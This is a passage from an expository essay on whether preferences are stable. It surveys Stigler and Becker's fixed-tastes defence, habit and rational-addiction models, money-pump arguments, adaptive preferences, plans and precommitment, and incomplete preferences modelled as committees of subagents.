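The best-known version of the defence comes from Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They read the title, a Latin proverb meaning "there is no disputing about tastes", as saying that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains: both are the same for everyone and do not change from year to year. People usually take the proverb to mean that argument has to stop once two people turn out to want different things. On Stigler and Becker's reading, if people behave differently, or one person's behaviour changes, economists should look for a difference in prices or incomes.

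To make this work, they need a broad notion of price. In their theory, people don't want goods for their own sake. They want things like the enjoyment of music, which they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. Enjoyment of music, M, depends on the hours t spent listening and on a stock S of "music capital", which grows with education and past listening:

M = M(t, S)

Suppose an hour of string quartets gives a newcomer 2 units of enjoyment and an experienced listener 5, and each values an hour of their time at £10. A unit of enjoyment then costs the newcomer £5 and the experienced listener £2. The experienced listener gets more enjoyment from music because each unit costs them less, so their taste for it need not have changed. The person who joined a choir for the company and now cares mostly about the music may likewise have become better at enjoying it.

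Suppose a newcomer to music listens for five hours to get 10 units of enjoyment. Once experienced, they need only four hours to get 20 units, but six to get 30. The theory therefore implies that people spend more time on music as they get to know it only if the amount of enjoyment they want grows by a larger proportion than the amount they get per hour.

Heroin works the opposite way. The user wants euphoria, and each use lowers the stock of "euphoric capital", so the next unit of euphoria takes more heroin. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 later. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 will then take 1.6 doses instead of one. They use more heroin and get less euphoria, though their desire for euphoria hasn't changed. This happens only if the user's demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, so Stigler and Becker call addiction the result of inelastic demand, whereas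 most people would call it the cause of inelastic demand.

They explain loyalty to familiar products and customs in much the same way. Finding a good supplier takes effort, so it is often easier to go back to the last one than to search again. Older people adapt less when their surroundings change because they have more knowledge suited to the old surroundings and fewer years to benefit from new knowledge.

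People follow fashion to gain social distinction, which they get by being early to adopt what others will later approve of. As more people buy the same jacket, it confers less distinction, and those who want distinction need a new one. This could explain why fashion is stronger in clothes than in houses, which last too long, and absent from car pistons, which nobody sees. But the jacket loses its appeal because of what other people buy, so although fashion may be a good example of apparent changes in taste, we can learn little from it about people whose own choices change what they want.

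### Habits and rational addiction

Stigler and Becker say little about how quickly these stocks of capital grow or shrink. Economists who study habits have been more definite. In the models that Jacobs surveys, utility in each period depends on present consumption x and a habit stock h, which is a weighted sum of past consumption:

U(t) = U(x(t), h(t))

h(t) = βx(t−1) + β²x(t−2) + β³x(t−3) + …

The number β lies between 0 and 1, so recent consumption counts for more than distant consumption. In one common version, a person's utility depends on how far their consumption exceeds their habit, x − h. If β = 1/3, someone who has drunk two cups of coffee a day for years has a habit stock of 1, so two cups put them 1 above it. Someone who has always drunk one cup a day has a stock of 0.5 and is 0.5 above it. If the two-cup drinker cuts down to one, their consumption on the first day only equals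 their habit, so they are worse off than the one-cup drinker even though both drink the same amount. By the second day their stock has dropped to about 0.67, and within a week it is almost the same as the one-cup drinker's.

The habit makes the second cup matter more to the drinker, but makes two cups less satisfying than they would be to someone without it. In the jazz-and-classical case, discussed below, repeating a choice only makes it more satisfying. Preferences depend on past choices in both cases, and a fixed utility function can represent either. Jacobs reports that many studies of household purchases have found habits like the drinker's, and several have not.

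Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, gave a similar stock to someone who plans their whole life in advance. The person's utility at each moment is u(y, c, S), where c is their consumption of the addictive good, y is their consumption of everything else and S is the stock left by past consumption of c. Leaving aside any money they spend on changing the stock directly, it moves according to

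dS/dt = c − δS

so it rises with consumption and fades at the rate δ. The person chooses the path of c and y that gives the greatest total utility over their life, discounting future utility at the rate σ and staying within their lifetime budget. The function u is the same throughout.

For such a person, the full price of a cigarette is the price in the shop plus the value of the harm it will do to their later utility and earnings. Past smoking therefore has two opposing effects. It makes another cigarette more rewarding, and Becker and Murphy write α_cS for the size of this effect. It can also make further damage more costly, which raises the full price. They measure this by α_SS, a negative number. In the simplest version of the model, smoking more now leads to smoking more later if and only if

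(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

Suppose that α_cS is 2, α_SS is −0.9 and δ is 0.2. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, the left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is more than 0.9, so cigarettes are addictive. For someone who discounts it at 2%, the left side is 0.84, so cigarettes are not addictive. Both people get the same rewards and harm from smoking, but only the one who cares less about the future can become addicted.

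When the effect of past on present consumption is strong enough, there is a tipping point. People whose stock is below it drift towards giving up, and those above it drift towards heavy use. A spell of stress can push somebody above it. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who started taking heroin in Vietnam, some of whom carried on after the war, when the stress had ended. Two people with the same utility function, wealth and prices can end up consuming very different amounts because of something that happened years ago. So path dependence alone doesn't show that a person's utility function has changed.

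Critics object that these addicts should be content, since they are carrying out their best available plan, yet real addicts are often miserable and some check into clinics. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. Becker later added that they may have taken a reasonable gamble on not getting hooked and lost. The model can explain the clinic by treating its fees as money spent to reduce the stock of past consumption. It has more trouble explaining why some addicts want somebody to take their options away, because a person following one consistent plan gains nothing from having fewer options.

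### Who would pay in advance

At any given moment, v(a, h) and the changing function u(t) assign the same utility to every act, so we can tell someone with a fixed utility function from someone whose tastes change only by how they rank whole sequences of choices in advance. Becker and Murphy's smoker ranks sequences this way, rather than just consulting v each time they want a cigarette, and so has a history-based utility in the full sense.

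Suppose a listener gets 1 from a jazz concert and 1 from a classical concert, and whichever they choose is worth 0.5 more next time. Over two concerts, the possible totals are

- repeating: 1 + 1.5 = 2.5
- alternating: 1 + 1 = 2

Before the first concert, the organisers announce that everyone will have to alternate unless they pay a fee. A listener who adds up utility over the whole sequence would pay up to 0.5, measured in units of utility. A listener who judges only by today's tastes values each of the four concerts at 1, so both plans come to 2 and they would pay nothing.

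If the organisers wait until after the first concert, both listeners would pay 0.5. By then the change has happened and is part of today's tastes. Only choices made before a change can show whether the person takes it into account. (Somebody might also predict the change perfectly and still refuse to pay for the sake of tastes they don't have yet, so refusing doesn't prove that they failed to see it coming.)

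In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel suppose that people's consumption and work shape their characteristics, that these characteristics affect how much satisfaction they get at each time, and that these satisfactions add up to lifetime well-being. Together, these assumptions give one fixed function from a person's complete history of consumption and work to their well-being. Albert and Hahnel show that if people know this function perfectly, a standard theorem still holds, which says that under the usual assumptions the outcome of a competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

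A companion theorem, that such an outcome exists, is less secure because its proof requires a mixture of two equally good bundles to be at least as good as either. Our listener's preferences break this condition, since two jazz concerts or two classical concerts are worth 2.5 and one of each is worth only 2. Albert and Hahnel expect this to be common when consumption is partly an investment in oneself. For instance, the more music lessons someone takes, the more each further lesson may add to their enjoyment of a lifetime of concerts.

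### Whether smokers look ahead

Governments sometimes announce tobacco tax rises in advance. If cigarettes will cost more next year, a smoker who plans ahead will expect to smoke less then. A strong habit will be more of a burden, so they have a reason to start cutting down now. A smoker who considers only today's tastes will wait until the price goes up. Becker and Murphy regard this difference as one of the main ways to distinguish these two kinds of smoker.

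Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this pattern and on the whole found it, since people smoked more when past or future prices were lower. They also found that a lasting price change affects smoking almost twice as much in the long run as in the short run. This second finding is evidence of habit but not of foresight, because even a habit that people never think about would take time to adjust.

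Becker and Murphy had earlier pointed to the response to health warnings. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, Americans cut their cigarette consumption per head by 34%. Smoking also fell by over a third among men in their early twenties, who had most reason to think of lung disease as remote. Becker and Murphy take this as clear evidence that most smokers are not short-sighted. These declines do suggest that people care about illness decades away. But a smoker can fear cancer without realising that smoking today will make them want to smoke more tomorrow, and the listener's fee depends on foreseeing that change in wants.

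The price tests are closer to what we need, but they are hard to carry out. The usual method is to fit an equation of the form

c(t) = b₀ + b₁c(t−1) + b₂p(t) + b₃c(t+1)

where c is consumption and p is price. If b₁ is positive, past smoking goes with present smoking, as it would if smoking were a habit. Researchers take a positive b₃ as a sign of foresight, because people who plan ahead adjust what they smoke now to what they expect to smoke later. To keep other influences out, they usually estimate past and future consumption from prices or taxes.

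Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the method to Canadian data on milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes. All three foods appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes. If milk consumption changes slowly for any reason, such as an ageing population, last year's and next year's figures will both resemble this year's. Simulations confirmed that the method tends to find rational addiction in any product whose consumption changes slowly. It also does so when even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. Auld and Grootendorst conclude that data of this kind often cannot be used to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

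Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think the equation is at fault. They replaced next year's consumption with next year's price and reanalysed the same Canadian data. Past consumption still had an effect for all four products, but the future price had a reliable effect only for cigarettes. The estimate for cigarettes was −0.140 (standard error 0.015), meaning that Canadians smoked less when the price was about to rise. For milk it was 0.285 (standard error 0.169).

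This restores some of the evidence for foresight among smokers. It is weaker evidence that milk drinkers ignore future prices, since the estimate for milk is also consistent with people buying considerably more when the price is about to rise. Dragone and Raggi count any effect of future prices as looking ahead, but someone who stocks up before a price rise has only predicted the price, whereas we would expect someone who has predicted their own habit to cut down. Even for cigarettes, tests like this use the price a year later as a stand-in for what smokers expected, and few smokers can have known it exactly.

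Experimenters can create a habit in the laboratory by paying people less for a given amount of "consumption" if they consumed a lot in earlier rounds. Jacobs describes two such experiments with opposite results. Ernst Fehr and Peter Zych found in 1998 that people consumed too much early on and did not learn to stop. Alexander Brown, Zhikang Eric Chua and Colin Camerer found in 2009 that people learned to stop within a few simulated lifetimes, and that those who first saw an example of somebody succeeding did almost as well as possible from the start.

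Outside these games, people often foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far or how fast. A listener who expected to gain 0.2 from repeating, but would actually gain 0.5, would pay a fee of 0.2. Most people are probably somewhere between the two listeners, so a fixed utility function over whole histories describes their choices from one to the next fairly well, but not how they prepare for changes in themselves.

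### A function that fits anything

The opposite objection is that the defence succeeds too easily. A person can violate the weak axiom only if the same options come up at least twice. If every option includes everything the person has done so far, no option ever comes up twice, so no series of choices can violate the axiom.

We can construct the utility function by assigning 1 to what the person did at each point, given their history, and 0 to everything else. This works even for someone who decides by tossing a coin, or for the victim of a money pump if we suppose that they like histories with a lot of trades in them. But it implies nothing about what either of them will do tomorrow, because tomorrow's history will be new. Jacobs makes the general point that a sufficiently complex set of stable preferences can rationalise any sequence of decisions after the fact.

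Jacobs also reports two criticisms of Stigler and Becker in particular. Tyler Cowen argued in 1989 that claiming that listening to music makes music more relaxing is no less arbitrary than claiming that it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel objected in 2005 that the economist can choose the amount of capital, what it does, and even what people are supposed to want. The theory's predictions about taxes show how much these choices matter. Stigler and Becker expected a tax to have relatively little effect on addicts' use of harmful goods. Eleven years later, Becker and Murphy concluded that lasting price changes tend to have larger long-run effects on addictive goods than on others. Both models assume fixed tastes, so that assumption can't be what produces either prediction.

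Stigler and Becker called their hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it only requires economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. They also thought it was demanding, because changes in taste can be used to explain any behaviour, while an explanation based on prices has to fit what economists know about prices, above all that people buy less of a thing when it costs more.

A more general reply is that we can restrict a history-based utility function by specifying beforehand which facts about the past matter, and how, so that people's choices can show it to be wrong. In the habit model, a person's past affects them only through the number h. Two otherwise identical coffee drinkers with the same h must therefore want the same amount of coffee at the same price, even if they reached that h in different ways. The rule for concerts is stricter. After three jazz concerts, jazz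 is worth 2.5 and classical is still worth 1, so a listener who then pays extra for a classical concert has refuted the rule.

This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer fixed tastes to changing ones. The rule that each concert adds 0.5 excludes exactly the same behaviour if we read it as a change in taste. Only restrictions like this one exclude any behaviour, and both accounts can include them. The two accounts differ only over foresight, where the evidence is mixed.

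A fixed utility function may be further from what happens in people's heads than preferences that change. Heroin acts directly on the brain, and it would be surprising if it altered the cost of euphoria but not what the user wants. The experiments with swapped photographs are harder to fit. To cover them, the history in v(a, h) would have to be the one people believe in, and falsely believing that they had chosen a face would somehow have to make it more rewarding to look at. The function is also very large. Someone who has chosen between two things twenty times could have any of more than a million histories, and a fixed ranking has to cover them all.

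### Fixed weights and shifting attention

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) object to this kind of approach for a similar reason. Treating every change of preference as a response to new information keeps tastes simple, but it requires assuming that people have beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of things. Dietrich and List propose keeping something much smaller fixed.

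In their theory, people prefer one option to another because of its properties, but only some properties are "motivationally salient" at any time, meaning that they influence the person's preferences. A fixed weighing relation ranks sets of properties, and a person prefers the option whose currently salient properties form the higher-ranked set. Preferences change when a property becomes salient or stops being so.

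Consider a student choosing between three degrees. Medicine has a great professor but little maths, physics has a lot of maths but no great professor, and biology has neither. The student's weighing relation puts having both properties first, then a great professor alone, then maths alone, then neither. What they prefer depends on what is salient:

| Salient properties | The student's preferences |
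|---|---|
| Great professor and maths | Medicine over physics, physics over biology |
| Great professor only | Medicine over the other two, which tie |
| Maths only | Physics over the other two, which tie |
| Neither | All three tie |

If the student stops caring who teaches them but still cares about maths, they will switch from medicine to physics. They have learned nothing new about either degree, and we need not assume that they foresaw or planned the switch.

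The theory isn't trivial either, because it allows this student only four of the thirteen possible rankings of three degrees, counting ties. For example, they could never come to prefer biology to medicine. If they did, we would have to give them a different weighing relation or accept that some other property was involved. An economist who kept adding properties after each surprise would again have a theory that fits anything.

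To apply this to choices that change preferences, we also need a rule for how choosing affects what is salient. Lee and Pezzulo's example of the chocolate bar and the orange suggests one, since having to choose between them made health salient. In the same way, a medical student who spends a year among admirers of a famous surgeon might come to care about great professors.

Whether the student's fundamental preferences change depends on whether the weighing relation counts as a preference. It looks very much like a preference between sets of properties. If it is one, the preference for physics over medicine derives from it, and salience has the role that beliefs have in the lottery case. Dietrich and List have then found another way to keep something fixed, because the fundamental preference stays the same while the derived ones change.

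For the same reason, the model cannot represent a change in the weighing itself. Suppose another student dislikes maths, so that their weighing relation ranks every set containing it below having neither property, and ranks a great professor above neither. Physics can then never beat medicine, because maths counts against it when salient and it has nothing in its favour otherwise. At best the two tie, when neither property is salient. Yet some people who hated maths at school grow to love it, often because they had to do a lot of it. The model also cannot represent a liking that grows a little with each outing, as Ana's does, because a property is either salient or not and the weighing relation only puts sets in order. A function over whole histories could represent both cases, but we would already have to know how much maths it takes to change someone's mind.

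## Sequences of choices: exploitation, foresight and plans

A fixed utility function over whole histories suits someone who foresees changes in their own tastes and plans around them. People who act on what they want at the moment may make choices that undo one another.

Suppose Ben rents pictures from a library that charges £1 for every exchange. He has picture A and pays £1 to swap it for picture B. Once B is on his wall, he tires of it and pays another £1 to get A back. He now has the picture he started with and £2 less. If his preference keeps reversing, the library can keep charging him until he runs out of money.

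This is a money pump, and philosophers use such cases to argue that certain preferences are irrational. The argument against Ben has five premises:

1. While Ben has A, he would rather have B and £1 less. While he has B, he would rather have A and £1 less.
2. He makes every exchange that he prefers at the time.
3. He therefore ends up with A and £2 less, when he could have kept A for nothing.
4. It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for nothing, if you know what offers are coming.
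5. If a person's preferences force them to do something irrational in any possible situation, those preferences are themselves irrational.

### Circular preferences and changing ones

Philosophers developed the argument with a different kind of person in mind, one whose preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a professor in 1955 who could have any of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth a slightly lower salary to him. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 for each swap. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

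The professor has all three preferences at once, so no ranking of the contracts could represent them at any time. Ben always has a ranking, but it puts B first while he has A and A first while he has B. Gustafsson assumes that people do not change their preferences during the series of offers, so his arguments, as they stand, do not apply to Ben.

Even if every argument of this kind succeeded, it would not follow that preferences must be stable, because none of the four conditions that the expected-utility theorem requires compares a person's preferences at different times. Bales (2023) goes through these conditions in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, where he asks whether advanced AI systems would have to maximise expected utility. Philosophers have offered money-pump arguments for completeness, for transitivity and for the rule about mixing two gambles with a third. For the fourth condition,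 continuity, they can show only that some people who violate it would pay a fixed sum to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is not a certain loss.

The professor can also avoid the dean's scheme by looking ahead. If he knows which offers are coming, he can reason backwards from the last one (backward induction). He would accept the final swap, so taking B would leave him with A and $60 less than he started with. He would rather stop at C, so he pays $20 once, for a contract he prefers to the one he had.

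Foresight does not protect the professor from every scheme. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) devised one that works despite foresight, in which the exploiter persists after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, objected that the reasoning assumed that people trust themselves to be rational even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson's book has a version that does not need this assumption. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A and make no further offers, for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, C for A.

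The professor would accept C at the end, so turning down B means getting C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Turning down the first offer therefore means getting B. He prefers having A and $20 less to having B, so he pays the $20 to keep A, the contract he already had.

### What Ben's losses show

If Ben looks ahead, he is harder to exploit than the professor. Suppose the library tells him it will make exactly ten offers, and he cares only about which picture he has at the end. At the last offer he will exchange whatever he has. If he exchanged A for B before then, he would later exchange B for A and be £2 poorer. He therefore does best, by his present preferences, to keep A until the tenth offer and then pay £1 for B. He will want A again after the offers end, but he will have paid only once, for the picture he wanted when he made his plan.

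It also matters whether Ben benefits from having B in the meantime. Someone who takes a ferry to an island and another one home ends up where they started with less money, and nobody thinks this is irrational. *A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion, makes the general point that people can have preferences about spending a while in one state and then moving to another. Someone who likes the sequence can rationally pay for every round.

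This is history-based utility again, and it could justify any choices if every difference in a person's past counted. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is rational to care about having had a picture for a month. But he argues that having A when you could have had the same thing for nothing does not differ from simply having A. So the argument has little force if Ben enjoys B for a month, and more if he makes both exchanges within a minute.

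Suppose, though, that Ben does waste his money. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that philosophers have disputed both main steps of the argument, from preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. Ben could avoid exploitation by staying away from the library, without changing his preferences, so the loss is at most a symptom of something wrong with them. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that objections of this kind work even against a newer version of the argument in which all the trades take place at once.

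For people whose preferences change, the weakest premise is that it is irrational to pay for what you could have had for nothing. Take Clara, who wants to spend next year's savings on a telescope but expects to want a guitar by then. A shop offers to put the telescope aside, with no refunds, for an extra £5. She pays, because otherwise she would end up with the guitar. The premise implies that she is irrational, since she could have waited and bought the telescope without the extra £5. Yet her preferences are ordinary, because anyone who expects to change which of two things they prefer, and cares now which one they will have, could be in her position.

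The professor might say that he could not trust himself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson replies that the professor cannot trust himself because his preferences are circular, so they are still to blame. Clara, however, cannot trust herself because she will want something else next year. Blaming her preferences for this would assume that a rational person's preferences stay the same, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Ben's losses may therefore show that he plans badly, but not that changing preferences are irrational.

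### Growing fond of things and tiring of them

Whether a person like Ben goes round in circles depends on the direction in which his preferences change. Let a and b be what the two pictures are worth to him in pounds when he has neither, and suppose that having a picture changes its value by k. He exchanges A for B if

b − 1 > a + k

and B for A if

a − 1 > b + k

Adding the two inequalities cancels a and b and gives k < −1. Ben will keep paying to swap the pictures back and forth only if having a picture lowers its value to him by more than £1, the price of an exchange. If he grows fond of whichever picture he has, k is positive and he will never pay to swap back.

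If k is positive, however, the picture he ends up with may depend on the one he is given. Suppose A is worth £5, B is worth £6 and k is 2. He values A at £7 if it is on his wall, and B at £8 if B is there instead, so he keeps whichever he is given. Ana's choice between swimming and cycling was path dependent in the same way.

With three or more options, growing fond of things may not be enough to prevent circles. Consider someone with these preferences:

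| What the person is used to | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Whenever this person moves to something they prefer, they still prefer it to what they left once they are used to it. But they will move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

The example comes from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who worked out conditions that exclude such circles. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he considers a person who consumes a basket of goods in each period. A basket "induces" the preferences the person would settle into if they kept consuming it. Preferences are adaptive if someone who prefers y to x when used to x always still prefers y once used to y, and the same holds if they like y at least as much as x. An improving sequence is a finite series of baskets in which each is better than the one before,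 judged by the preferences that the earlier one induced.

In the simplest version, this period's preferences are those induced by last period's basket. Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence can return to its starting point, provided that three conditions hold:

- Continuity: a preference for one basket over another survives small enough changes in the baskets and in the person's tastes.
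- Non-satiation: whatever the person's tastes, having more of every good in a basket is better.
- Regularity: if we draw two curves through the same basket, each joining baskets that the person likes equally under one set of tastes, the curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

This version of regularity applies to two goods. With more goods, it must hold in every two-dimensional slice through the origin and any two baskets. In addition, whenever someone can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y as the middle step.

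The proof is long, but it becomes short if we assume that utilities before and after a change of taste are comparable, and that people get the most out of a basket when they are used to it. Write U(y; x) for the utility of y to someone used to x. A move from x to y that the person regards as an improvement then gives

U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y)

Moving to y raises the person's utility, and getting used to y raises it further or leaves it the same. Since utility is higher after every step, the sequence can never lead back to its start.

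Von Weizsäcker also proves a result in the other direction. Suppose that continuity and non-satiation hold, that no improving sequence is circular, and that a person's initial tastes do not affect what they eventually buy at given prices and with a given budget. Then preferences must be adaptive, and there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improving sequence leads from x to y.

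This allows some comparisons that seemed impossible. Someone used to mild food may prefer it to hot food, but would prefer hot food if they were used to that. Switching all at once would not be an improvement in either direction. But they might enjoy each meal more if it had slightly more chilli than the last, until they reached the hot food, and there might be no such gradual route back. V would then be higher for the hot food.

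V describes what people end up buying, although it does not guide any single choice. In one of von Weizsäcker's examples, a 10% rise in the relative price of a good reduces its consumption relative to another good by about 5% at first and about 10% once tastes have adjusted. An economist who looked only at the eventual purchases could explain them with V without noticing that preferences had changed.

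But the conditions exclude many cases. The circle in the table is possible because the person can have only A, B or C, with nothing in between, and many choices between jobs or cities are like this too. The condition about eventual purchases excludes people like Ana, for whom the starting point matters. Von Weizsäcker expects such people to end up with something better than its near alternatives but not necessarily the best they could have reached. The first theorem needs a further assumption when tastes change continuously rather than once per period.

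Von Weizsäcker argues that people who tire of things seem to be a counterexample only when we look at short periods. Someone who wants fish after several days of meat has a constant preference for a varied diet, which we can see by looking at what they eat over a month. Likewise, Ben may want six months with each picture every year. Looking at longer periods would not help if he tired of each picture before leaving the library.

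### The potential addict

Clara paid to stop herself acting on a preference that she did not have yet. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1955, when Robert Strotz asked what people should do if they expect to abandon their own plans. In 1976, Peter Hammond illustrated it with a potential addict, who is deciding whether to try a drug. At first she values the possible outcomes as follows:

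| Outcome | Value before trying the drug |
|---|---|
| Trying it and stopping | 3 |
| Never trying it | 2 |
| Trying it and becoming addicted | 0 |

Once she has tried the drug, she will prefer continuing to stopping. There are three ways she might choose.

If she is naive, she picks the plan that looks best and ignores the coming change in her preferences. She tries the drug, intending to stop, but then makes a new plan to continue. She ends up addicted, which is the worst outcome by her original preferences.

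If she is sophisticated, she takes her later preference as given when she plans. Trying the drug would lead to addiction, so she abstains, which gives her 2 rather than 0.

If she is resolute, she plans to try the drug and then stop, and she keeps to the plan even though by then she would prefer to continue, so she gets 3. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed and defended this third approach.

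A sophisticated person may be uncertain whether she will stop. If she thinks she will stop with probability p, trying the drug has an expected value of 3p, so she should try it only if p is more than two thirds. People often underestimate how much their tastes will change, so she might easily set p too high and end up no better off than if she were naive.

Sophisticated choosers can also gain from precommitment, which means restricting their own later options. If a clinic could guarantee that she would stop, the guarantee would be worth 1 to her, the difference between stopping and never trying. Becker and Murphy's rational addict, who never departs from a plan, would gain nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. Milder methods,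 such as a promise to a friend, make abandoning a plan less attractive.

Present bias is the best-known case of a foreseeable reversal. In one common model, a reward of x that is d days away is worth x/(1 + d) today. Suppose a person can have £50 on one day or £100 three days later. When the £50 is ten days away, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1. When the £50 is available immediately, it is worth 50 and the £100 is worth 25. The person switches to preferring the £50 when it is two days away.

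People can mean to save for retirement for years without doing so because they always prefer to start next month, but when next month comes they would rather spend the money. A naive saver keeps making the same plan, while a sophisticated one might join a pension scheme that takes the money from their pay and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period means they are always deciding about next month's money, which they prefer to save.

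The saver's preferences reverse simply because the date gets closer, so the saver cannot prevent the reversal. The potential addict can avoid changing her preferences by not trying the drug. But both can take the same three approaches. Present bias is only part of the explanation for reversals, as Halevy's experiment with students showed.

### Whether to keep to a plan

On the face of it, resolute choice is the best of the three approaches, because the potential addict gets 3 without paying anybody for a guarantee. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that being rational means following whichever way of deliberating serves your concerns best overall, rather than always doing what serves them best at the time. This sometimes requires keeping to a plan that you would now prefer to drop.

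Gauthier and McClennen apply this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before you need to drink anything, so by then you will have no reason to drink the toxin. If you know this tonight, you can hardly form the intention. Resolute people can form it because they will drink the toxin, so they get the money. Many philosophers find it absurd to drink something harmful for no further benefit, and count this against the theory.

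Gustafsson has a more general objection. If a person's preferences include everything they care about, then it is irrational to act against them at the moment of choice, whatever the person planned earlier. Defenders might answer that the plan changes what the person wants or is able to do. But if the potential addict can make herself stop wanting the drug, or make herself unable to take it, she has an option that the original problem did not include. Either would be a form of precommitment and might have drawbacks.

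She might instead care about keeping her resolutions for its own sake. Then we described the outcomes wrongly, because stopping as planned is worth more to her than we assumed. If it is worth more than continuing, she doesn't prefer to continue, so she doesn't need to be resolute.

These objections show that resoluteness, if it is a separate approach at all, requires acting against one's present preferences. They do not settle whether this is irrational, since McClennen and Gauthier deny that a rational person must always act on her present preferences. Their case is stronger when being resolute leaves a person better off even by her new preferences. Suppose that after trying the drug the potential addict values continuing at 5, stopping at 3 and never having tried it at 2. If she stops, she is better off by these preferences than if she had been sophisticated and abstained, so she has some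 reason to be glad that she is resolute. Gustafsson would reply that abstaining is no longer possible, so she is now choosing only between continuing, which she values at 5, and stopping, which she values at 3.

But suppose that stopping is so unpleasant that she now assigns a value of 4 to never having tried the drug. By her new preferences, being resolute would leave her worse off than either being sophisticated or continuing. The only argument for keeping to the plan is that she used to prefer it, and it isn't clear why this should matter to her now.

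Michael Bratman's theory of planning leads to a similar result. He argues that people should take seriously how they will see things when a plan is complete, and should generally avoid changes to it that they will regret. A saver who spends the money today will probably regret it in retirement, so on this theory they should keep saving. An addict who comes to love the drug permanently will have no such regret. Sticking to a plan is therefore easier to justify when someone faces a passing temptation than when what they want has changed for good.

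Plans can also help people whose preferences do not change. Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn the current up one step, to a maximum of 1,000, and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up a step, yet at the top he would give up the whole fortune to escape the pain. He could avoid this outcome by deciding in advance where to stop and keeping to that decision. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that he does not need a plan, as long as he stops at some acceptable point.

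### When a person cannot rank the options

Past choices can affect later ones even if preferences neither change nor form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kay, whose preferences are incomplete. She doesn't prefer a six-day beach holiday with her children to a two-month painting course, or the course to the holiday, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, an extra day at the beach would make her prefer the holiday, but she doesn't prefer a seven-day holiday to the course.

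This can lead to a loss. Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. She swaps it for the course, which she likes no less, and then swaps the course for the six-day holiday, which she likes no less than the course. She has lost a day at the beach, though neither swap went against her preferences. Her preferences did not require her to swap, so an exploiter could not rely on her to do so. Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which she would have to pay, given some further assumptions about how a cautious person chooses.

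Kay can avoid this loss by keeping what she has unless she prefers the alternative. John Wentworth discusses this rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019), using the example of someone who keeps whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom. The person never pays for a series of trades that returns them to where they started, but what they end up with depends on what they had first. Two people with Kay's preferences could spend their summers quite differently because one of them heard about the painting course a week earlier.

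To an observer, Kay would look like somebody who grows fond of whatever she has. We could tell the difference by replacing her holiday with the painting course. She would pay something to get the holiday back if she had grown fond of the idea of it, but she would keep the course if she could not rank the two options.

Wentworth compares such a person to a committee in which every member has a utility function and can veto any change. One member might care only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms. With a finite number of options, a large enough committee can represent any preferences that don't go in circles. This includes path-dependent preferences if the description of each option includes enough of the past. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. The committee can represent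 this if New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia count as different options. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour is close to the decisions of such a committee, but does not test this.

One objection is that a committee of this kind misses opportunities, and a speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presses it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accept the point and withdraw the earlier claim that these preferences involve no loss. They imagine sharing a pizza over which each has a veto, with the following utilities:

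| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up his veto with a certain probability, and they choose the probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before. They will then have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep making such deals until it behaves like a single person with a utility function.

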